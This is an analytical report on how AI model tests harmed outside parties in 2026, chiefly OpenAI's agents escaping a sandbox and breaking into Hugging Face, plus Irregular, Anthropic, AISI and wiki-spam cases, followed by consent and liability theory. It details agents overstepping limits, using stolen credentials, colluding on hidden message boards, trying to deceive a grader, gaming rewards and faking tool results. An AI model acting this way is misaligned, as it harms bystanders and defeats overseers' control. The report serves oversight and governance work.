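# Governing frontier AI tests that put outside parties at risk without their consent

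## How can a test of an AI model harm people who have no part in it?

Companies that develop AI models run them many thousands of times before release, either to measure what they can do or to train them. Many of these runs give the model working tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which let it affect computers other than the one it runs on. In 2026 developers and evaluators found that models under test had entered the systems of companies and governments unconnected to the test.

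Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability available at the time, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. A test is any run that measures or trains such a model before or outside ordinary release. The developer may run the test or leave it to an evaluator, either a private firm such as the Israeli security company Irregular or a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An outside party is a person or organisation that neither runs the test nor agreed to be exposed to it.

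Most of the risk comes from agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can take a series of actions on computers or the internet. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* explains that people supply the goal and the tools, and the model then picks a step, observes the result and uses it to pick the next. During a test, an agent may take a bad step on somebody else's machine before anyone reads the log, whereas a chatbot's bad answer stays in the log until a person reads it and decides what to do with it.

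### One evaluation from start to finish

Capture-the-flag exercises are a common way to measure hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how they work. An engineer invents a company, builds a small network of machines to represent it, and hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on one of them. The network sits in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching other systems. The engineer writes instructions that describe the fictional scenario, ask for the flag and state that there is no internet access. The instructions do not prescribe a method, because the exercise is meant to show which methods the model can find.

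Then the team starts the agent. The agent issues a command, reads the output and repeats until it finds the flag or runs out of time. The team does the same with other scenarios and models, and the success rates help the developer decide what protections a model needs before release. Software keeps a transcript of each run, though perhaps nobody reads it closely.

A test run on a closed network does not put outsiders at risk. But in one exercise by Irregular, the test machines had a live internet connection that the team running it did not know about. Irregular's engineers had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. They normally check for such overlaps, but the check missed this domain because it was obscure, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The agent stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it targeted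 the real company.

Irregular stressed that the instructions listed the internal addresses of the intended target and never sent the model anywhere else. Anthropic noted that its prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. Both accounts can be true, because the instructions named a target without telling the model to stay within it.

### Why developers switch the safeguards off

Released models have safeguards, including refusal training, filters and monitors, that restrict what they will do for users. If a filter blocks an agent's commands during a hacking test, a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill or only that the filter worked. A developer who cannot tell which has learned little about what would happen if the filter failed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives this as the institute's reason for disabling developers' filters and describes the practice as common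 in frontier evaluations. Testers remove more safeguards for some tests than for others. For the exercises described above, Anthropic removed its misuse filters and usual monitoring but kept the model's safety training. For some other tests, it uses versions that lack that training as well.

This leaves the sandbox as nearly the only protection for outsiders. Anthropic wrote that running without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a later experiment on how often a model compromises infrastructure during one hard cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. These findings deserve some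 caution because the developers were assessing their own products. If they are even roughly right, safeguards oddly protect paying customers but not the strangers a model can reach through a leaky sandbox.

### Training runs carry the same risk

Training, as well as formal evaluation, can put outside parties at risk. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, many of which require tools, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used sandboxes for both training and evaluation, and the problem that led to the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, began in training.

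OpenAI reported that in May 2026 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break through an internal software service to reach the internet. It failed, but other agents succeeded within three weeks.

Training increases the risk in two ways. First, it involves so many tasks that, as OpenAI conceded, it is difficult to make sure every one can be solved by the intended route. Second, it can reward misbehaviour. An agent assigned to recreate a piece of software found a way to the hidden original, copied it and earned a high score, so training reinforced what it had done. OpenAI found that this sort of probing grew more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. A training run can therefore put outsiders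 at risk directly and also produce a model that is more dangerous to evaluate afterwards.

An AI agent may hack outside systems even when nobody has asked it to. Live Science reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government site for Medicare statistics while researching public healthcare spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation, records in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that agents probed its website and impersonated its staff in October 2026. The agents were taking part in another firm's alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

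### The routes to harm, and who bears them

The simplest way is through a misconfigured test environment, where engineers believe the sandbox is closed but it is open. The agent then needs no great skill to do damage, because it can keep looking until it finds a badly defended system. So the harm tends to fall on organisations with weak security and on the people whose records they hold. The victims may never notice. Anthropic's models entered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. One mistake can also affect several developers' tests. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the repair took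 less than a day.

A sandbox can also be set up exactly as planned and still fail, because its software may contain undiscovered flaws that checking the settings won't reveal. OpenAI's agents got out through the internal service that supplied them with software packages, which had its own internet connection for that purpose. A model that leaves its sandbox this way is less likely to choose its target at random, since it looks for places that might hold the answer to its task. OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their evaluation. Tasks that the models could not solve seem to have driven much of this behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198.

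The agents also harmed bystanders. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and they used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base for further attacks.

An agent can cause harm without targeting anyone, because publishing something to a shared service exposes everyone who uses that service. In one of the Anthropic exercises, an agent put a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company with no connection to the scenario.

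Milder cases are more a nuisance than an attack. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses the term "agent spam" for posts that agents leave on outside sites, which the sites' operators may have to clean up. Citing data that Reuters reviewed, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate. Agents may also harm people whose data the developer holds. In *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI would not say whether the images identified real people. Users may have let OpenAI train on their images, but that does not mean they agreed to have them published.

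Evaluators also deliberately run some tests on the live internet. AISI gave its agents open access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though no agent had escaped containment. The person most exposed was an open-source maintainer. An agent used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

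There is still a serious case for such tests. Bloomberg reported that both Lahav and AISI think controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to measure some models' hacking ability.

Anthropic traced its incidents to six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's figure is about one in twelve. The models, tasks and counting methods differ, so the two rates can't be compared precisely, but a low rate across mostly closed environments is a poor guide to what happens in open ones.

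None of these incidents did damage on a very large scale. The remaining route to harm, a rare failure with enormous losses, has so far only been inferred. For example, if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have reached anyone who installed the project. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

A developer's tests can pose a serious risk to outsiders even if none has yet caused harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one run in ten million causes $10 billion of damage. The average damage is then $1,000 per run, yet a developer that performs a million runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster. The people harmed would be many steps removed from the test. They might not be able to trace their losses to it, and the developer might not have the money to repay them. Losses far short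 of human extinction would still ruin a great many people. Lahav dismisses talk of catastrophe and puts the chance of extinction by the end of the decade "very close to zero", and he may be right about extinction.

### How this differs from a penetration test

Attacking real computers to test them is a long-established and accepted practice. In an authorised penetration test, an organisation hires specialists to try to break into its own systems. The two sides agree beforehand which systems the testers may attack, which methods they may use and when they must stop. The organisation knows whom to call if something breaks, and it receives the findings.

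OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, described an "authorization boundary" around AISI's simulated network and said it would review how it agrees on scope and stop conditions with evaluators. But those agreements are only between the developer and the evaluator. The owner of a real website has not agreed to the test, does not know whom to contact, and cannot tell the test from a crime. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, so until then even OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face that the intrusion came from a test.

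One could reply that the stranger gets a free security audit. There is something in this, since Anthropic did work with the organisations it reached to repair the damage. A client of a penetration tester gets the same help, though, and also chose to have the test. (Whether people may ever impose a risk on others without that choice is a moral question, and a harder one.)

### External cost

Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone other than those who decide on the activity. The developer pays for the staff, computing power and delay that a test involves, but not automatically for the time and money that outsiders spend dealing with its effects. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists some of the work the intrusion required: replacing credentials, adding controls to its systems, hiring forensic specialists, reporting to the police and keeping staff at work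 around the clock. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. An organisation has to spend time checking for losses even if it finds none.

External costs can lead developers to skip worthwhile precautions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an extra check of the sandbox costs $50,000 and removes a 1% chance of a $20 million loss to outsiders. The check prevents $200,000 of expected harm, far more than it costs. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of any loss, the check saves it only $20,000, and a team under time pressure will skip it. Real developers do suffer some of the harm, through damaged reputations and interrupted work; OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained internet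 access in September. Testing also has external benefits, because the public gains when a developer discovers a dangerous ability before release, and a ban on risky tests would eliminate those benefits.

Four tools can reduce the harm to outside parties or make the developer pay for it. Notice before a test or after an accident gives outside parties or the authorities information they can use to protect themselves. Limits restrict in advance what a model can reach during a test and the conditions under which it may run. Monitoring lets someone see a run going wrong and stop it, and lets others check the developer's account of what happened. Compensation makes those responsible for a test pay for the harm it does, which also gives them a reason to prevent it.

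## What have such tests done to outside parties so far?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about three days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. This is the most severe thing that OpenAI has found its models doing to anyone outside the company. The events that led to the intrusion began in the spring, and OpenAI's staff noticed parts of them several times before it happened.

### From a missing file to a break-in

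OpenAI's agents got their software packages from an internal server that ran JFrog's Artifactory. The agent that could not open its spreadsheet files on 8 May tried to break through this server and left a stray file on it. Four days later, by OpenAI's account, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. On 13 May other agents found notes like this one and began to write their own. The agents could do all this without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the server for installing software.

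Also on 13 May, an agent that needed the same file and had web access searched Hugging Face for it, using a login token that one of the platform's users had left exposed. On 26 May, agents found six such tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a small application on Hugging Face that relayed their web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion, but its agents were using other people's accounts without permission two months before Hugging Face announced a problem.

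Around 26 May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package server. They were working on ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

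So the run went on for another week. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. Staff investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that the agents had taken control. They took the server offline, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes the agents had used, and told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

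The advice of 27 June was understandable, because the agents were hacking inside OpenAI's own network as part of a hacking exercise, and the alert did not show that anyone else was at risk. The restart is harder to defend, because by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server with its own internet connection. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, but the new runs used the same evaluation, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of agents passing messages to one another. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

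The repairs held for less than two days. At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the agents' transcripts. The earliest runs covered in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), began at about 9 pm on 7 July (all times here are UTC). According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent reached the public internet at six minutes past midnight.

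On the evening of 8 July an agent set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. On 9 July agents broke into an application run by a Modal customer, which gave them freer access to the internet. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them for the others to use.

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their confidential settings when they processed it. That afternoon, agents ran their first commands on one of those servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers that work as one system. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think a process outside the agents probably killed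 them. The rest were still copying source code on 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut them out.

On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account of an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents and said it did not know which model the agents used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role in the Hugging Face breach through a 19 July alert about a separate intrusion, in which agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. While cleaning up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They called Hugging Face,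 which had already replaced two of the same logins and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

Nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found out because agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face had the server name in its records and might have made the connection on its own, but nobody can say when.

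### What the agents took, and from whom

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still assessing the damage. OpenAI published a much longer account in August. Agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They also changed a private code repository and proposed an update from it, but the update never reached the running product. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download.

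The agents used public repositories on Hugging Face to store and retrieve files, including some of the stolen material. One agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Other people may find files that agents leave in public, so the harm from such a break-in can go beyond the developer's own access to the material.

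Several outside parties had even less to do with the evaluation than Hugging Face did. One was a user from whose account the agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. Another was the Modal customer, whose application required no login. Modal said its platform was not compromised. A third was the owner of an account on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in that account from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI has found no damage to the service beyond the use of the account. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* reports that the agents used exposed logins on at least four other services to relay and store data.

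Hugging Face ran into one further problem that nobody had planned for. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and tried to do it with leading commercial AI models. The providers' filters refused, because they could not tell a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own machines. OpenAI had switched off its own filters for the agents, so for a few days the intruder was working under fewer restrictions than the people trying to understand the intrusion. (Hugging Face was careful to add that this is no argument against having such filters.)

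### Why hundreds of agents joined in

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the first technique worked, nearly all the agents on the board joined in, with over 90% of the 533 active there during the attack taking part.

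About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that takes effect only when a company releases a model would therefore not have covered most of the agents.

The agent that started the board had an impossible task. It had to use one specific flaw in a program to extract a flag, but the program discarded the only output the flaw could affect. After seven hours it asked any other agent for ideas. Many others were in the same position. According to Fortune (2026), the experts who built ExploitGym had speculated that some of its tasks might be impossible, and Wijk and colleagues cite the builders' estimate of 30 to 40%. The share OpenAI's models have never solved is lower, at 22%, perhaps because an agent can sometimes get the flag by a route other than the required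 one.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the hacking. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, since OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company, because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the grading worked.

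OpenAI's own report gives a simpler explanation: the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the search for clues about the grader mattered more, since many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. A developer that accepts OpenAI's explanation would try to keep answer keys out of reach, which would not have helped much if the agents were looking for clues about the grader. In both explanations, impossible tasks are largely to blame, and developers can look for such tasks and remove them.

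The agents that joined later described the attack in their written reasoning as out of scope and unethical. They took part anyway, because they reasoned that research into cheating would be useful to everyone on the board. They also had what Wijk and colleagues call a general inclination to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that the habit carried over to improvised channels. Some agents even ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn something about the grader from the results.

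The numbers in these findings look fairly solid. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The findings about motives are less certain. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained tool results that an agent had faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

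### One contractor and four developers

The cases linked to Irregular had a much more ordinary cause. The test set-up had an unnoticed internet connection, and it used an invented company that shared its name with a real domain. The cases involved Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, but they are closer to one containment failure than four, because Irregular was running tests for all of them and a mistake in its set-up could expose outsiders to whichever model came next. This shows the risk of relying on a single evaluator, but it is weak evidence about how careful the four developers were with the tests they ran themselves.

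The mistake also explains only part of what happened. An open connection lets an agent reach a real company, and a matching domain name gives it a reason to, but most of the agents never did. Explaining why a few did also requires looking at the model and its instructions. These agents did not have to get past any barrier to the internet, unlike OpenAI's agents, which kept working for days to get out. The outside parties were unlucky to have matching domain names.

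ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports a fourth incident at Anthropic, which the company had missed when it scanned some 141,000 transcripts and found the first three. The scan may have missed other incidents too, even though Anthropic had every reason to do it well, since it was going to publish the results.

### When the evaluator leaves the connection open on purpose

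AISI ran its 122 tests between 25 and 28 July, giving agents open access to the live internet. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident four days before the first test, so the danger was already in the news. These dates are consistent with AISI's admission that it had been slow to revisit an old judgment about the risk.

The agents had permission to use the internet, so no software failed in the ten runs that went wrong. The most worrying of the unsanctioned actions is the pressure on the open-source maintainer, because the agent targeted a person and the only safeguard left was that person's refusal. At Hugging Face, the agents instead looked for flaws in software, which a company can patch once it knows about them.

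The runs were hacking exercises, which push an agent toward attacking things, so the figure of ten in 122 does not measure how often agents with internet access do harm. The runs do show that a working sandbox is not enough if the test plan leaves it open.

### Agent spam, and the German wiki

Most of the outside parties that OpenAI has been notifying suffered nothing like what happened to Hugging Face. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* lists the company's anonymised summaries, which separate agent spam from more serious categories such as bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials and sending commands that a site should not accept.

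The best-documented case of agent spam occurred on DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. OpenAI had given a group of agents controlled web access for a research task and had tried to make most of that access read-only. Some very old wiki software does not properly separate reading a page from changing it, and the agents used this flaw to leave messages for one another. Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, so an agent that found an answer would post it so that the next one would not have to find it again.

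In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up. On 16 June the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June they had worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began saving backup copies under names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from one last burst at the start of July. As far as anyone knows, no one lost money or data. But the moderator, who looks after the old website in their spare time, spent part of June trying to clean up after agents that were faster and had started to work around the deletions.

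The attribution to OpenAI is firm. Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the messages by looking for public sites that agents might be able to write to. Sources inside OpenAI told Reuters that the company had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several internet sites, but only after Reuters published the story (Fortune, 2026).

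The reason OpenAI had kept quiet is still disputed. Reuters' sources said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation, but did not rule out that others had. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be reported in research publications, and that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

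Other reports of agent spam are less certain. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported on 12 more websites. One case involved Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The agents' requests left one user's access key and queries about FBI crime data in a log that anybody could read. The evidence comes from outsiders interpreting public traces, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune. The reports are plausible because the behaviour closely resembles the wiki case, but they don't have the same confirmation.

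OpenAI has acknowledged the cases involving American government sites. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article that relays BBC reporting, names the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Census Bureau and the Department of Education. OpenAI says the agents first looked for authorised sources of public information, and that some then tried to get past a site's protections. The data were public, but agents republished SEC data on another website, which OpenAI had not intended. This could matter if someone mistook the copy for the official version. The case of the Australian Medicare portal is similar.

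On 13 July, agents placed a malicious package in the Organization 1 account, using RubyGems, the package format for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI describes this in its own technical report, so there is little doubt that the agents were OpenAI's. Their target was OpenAI's package server, not Ruby programmers in general, and they used the package to take it over. The outside party was the account's owner, who was unknowingly hosting the file. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the agent put its malicious package on a public registry, where strangers installed it.

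The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Cause | Outside party | Harm | Who found it, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | Agents with impossible tasks escaped through a package server | Hugging Face and some of its users | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took credentials, private data and source code | Hugging Face, in about two days; OpenAI recognised its own agents after nine |
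| Modal customer's application (OpenAI) | The same escape; the application required no login | The customer | Agents took control of the application and attacked others from it | Hugging Face contacted Modal after four days |
| Irregular-linked tests (Anthropic's cases) | The test network had an internet connection that the team did not know about | Three organisations, and the owners of 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Agents entered real systems | Anthropic, when it reviewed past runs; the organisations it reached had noticed nothing |
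| Live-internet runs (AISI) | AISI allowed open internet access | An open-source maintainer, among others | Agents took unsanctioned action in ten runs; AISI found no real-world damage | AISI, which published its own report |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Agents restricted mainly to reading found a site they could write to | The wiki and its moderator | About 13,000 edits in one week | The moderator noticed after nine days; outside researchers publicly named OpenAI after 15 weeks |
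| User images (OpenAI) | Agents moved data that their tasks did not require them to move | ChatGPT users | 53 images ended up on hosting sites | OpenAI, in a review that followed the Hugging Face case |

In the two cases that OpenAI did not discover itself, the outside party noticed a problem well before anyone could tell it who was responsible. Hugging Face has a security team and a detection system that uses AI to sort through warnings. The wiki had a moderator who saw spam and deleted it, with no particular reason to suspect an AI company. An organisation without a security team or a moderator would probably have learned nothing until a developer wrote to it.

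### What developers looked for

These are only the cases that someone looked for and chose to publish, so their sum is not a reliable measure of the total harm.

The figures count different things. If one counts agents or runs, the Hugging Face case is by far the largest, with about 700 agents compared with six runs at Anthropic and ten at AISI. If one counts the organisations whose systems the agents entered, Anthropic's six runs reached three, while most of the 700 agents were attacking the same company. Neither count reflects how much damage a run nearly did, as in the case of the maintainer.

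What researchers find also depends on how they search. The researchers who found the German wiki asked Kimi K3, an AI model, which kinds of software an agent might be able to write to with read-only access. Its suggestions included old wikis, where the researchers then found agents. This method could only find messages that agents had left in public. An agent that entered a private system and took something would leave traces in that system's logs, which outside researchers cannot see, and in the developer's records, which only the developer can see.

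Developers then decide which of their findings to call incidents. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security breach, followed the usual procedure for one, and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It did not announce the wiki case because it regarded that behaviour as another example of misalignment it had already documented in its research. The agents behaved similarly in both cases, using somebody else's website to pass each other answers or ways to cheat, but a count of security breaches would have included only the Hugging Face case.

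OpenAI has not named all the organisations involved because several asked it not to, and it lets each of them decide whether to go public. This is fair to the organisations, which may want to fix a weakness before disclosing it, but outsiders often can't check a developer's description of an incident against the victim's.

The count of affected organisations could also be too high, because a notice means only that an organisation may have a problem. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, and it expects some of them to conclude that the information was intentionally public or that the agent did nothing worrying.

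The known cases probably understate the harm. The companies that have disclosed the most are also the ones known to have searched hardest, and a developer with no known incidents may have had none or may not have looked. OpenAI is still searching its data and expects the work to take months. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts the amount of data at roughly 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. OpenAI told ITPro that it is prioritising cases by type and severity. It is also working backward from July, one month at a time, so an organisation that its agents disturbed in the winter may be among the last to hear about it.

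## When is it acceptable to expose people to a risk they have not agreed to?

If a developer needed permission from everyone its agents might reach, a single refusal would stop the test. The developer would have to ask almost everyone with a computer on the internet, because sandboxes fail in ways that nobody predicted and an escaped agent picks its own targets. The same rule would stop most other activities too. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) calls the result "a society of stalemates", because any resident could forbid a stranger to drive through town and the stranger could forbid the resident to heat a house with coal.

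If testers need no consent, they decide how much danger other people must put up with. Philosophers and legal scholars have long looked for a middle ground between requiring everyone's consent and requiring no one's. They were mostly thinking of cars, factories and aeroplanes, but their answers apply fairly well to AI tests and have the same gaps there.

### Should the tester ask first, or pay afterwards?

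In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes rights as a boundary around each person, which others may normally cross only with that person's consent. He then asks why anyone should forbid a crossing if the person responsible pays for the damage.

One reason to require consent beforehand is that paying compensation afterwards divides the gains unfairly. Nozick defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would pay up to $5,000 to attack someone's server, and the owner would accept as little as $1,000. If they bargained, they would agree on a price between the two. If the company may attack first and compensate later, the owner gets only $1,000 and the company keeps the whole $4,000 gain.

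Another reason is fear. Nozick imagines someone who hears that a stranger may break their arm next month and will pay them $2,000 if he does. Most people would spend the month in dread, and those whose arms were not broken would get nothing for their fear. Nozick doesn't think he would feel this way if someone might take his car for a while and pay for the inconvenience. Having to replace a few passwords seems closer to having the car taken. But a clinic would have reason to dread finding its patients' records on a public website, and money would not make the records private again.

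Nozick would not forbid every act that infringes someone's rights without their consent. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or getting consent would be more trouble than the act is worth. He would allow some acts in such cases if those responsible compensate the victims afterwards, the acts do not spread fear, and their net benefit is large.

Acts that only might harm someone are harder to judge. Nozick lists three options: forbid the act, allow it if the actor pays those it actually harms, or allow it if the actor pays everyone it puts at risk. The most serious objection to his theory is that it does not settle which option applies. He could say that a risk violates someone's rights once the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the size of the harm) exceeds some threshold. But in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights,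 so he can't easily say that small amounts don't count. He admits that he has no principled place to set the threshold. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's account of when others may forcibly prevent a risky act "radically mistaken". In Nozick's defence, a theory can decide clear cases without an exact threshold, and a tester that could easily have asked for consent but didn't is in the wrong wherever the threshold lies.

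Nozick is clearer about when a ban requires compensation. He thinks society owes compensation to an epileptic whom it forbids to drive, because nearly everyone drives, but not to a manufacturer whom it forbids to use an unusually dangerous process. Few people run frontier models with their safeguards off, so a developer forbidden to do so would have little claim to compensation.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect an entitlement, meaning anything the law lets someone have or do. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without asking the holder, as long as they pay a price that a court or other public body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell it even if they want to.

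Calabresi and Melamed explain the need for liability rules with the example of a park. The 100,000 citizens of a town would pay an average of $100 each for it, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. Everyone could gain, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the town gets no park. A public body can solve this by setting the price. Accidents are a more extreme case, since under a property rule drivers would have to buy the right to injure a stranger before any accident happened.

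The trouble with liability rules is that they let people "compel transfers to themselves and pay damages", as *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) puts it. A rich developer could run tests on strangers' servers without their consent and pay for the harm. The court might also set the damages too low, as Calabresi and Melamed concede, because it cannot tell how much the loss matters to the owner.

The law can protect the same property differently against different people. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a private buyer needs the owner's agreement to get a house, while a government may take it without agreement if it pays compensation. The law could likewise require permission for a planned intrusion into a server but only compensation for an accidental one. The unnoticed internet connection in Irregular's exercises was an accident. AISI's live-internet runs fall in between, because AISI chose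 to leave the connection open but could not have named the people its agents would bother. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is also hard to call a pure accident, given what its staff already knew.

Inalienability, a rule that a right cannot be sold, matters when a sale would hurt third parties who are too numerous to bargain. If Hugging Face had sold OpenAI permission to attack its servers, users with private files there would have borne some of the risk without agreeing to it. A legislature might reasonably refuse to recognise such a permission, or limit it to machines that hold nobody else's data.

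### Can the tester justify the risk to each person?

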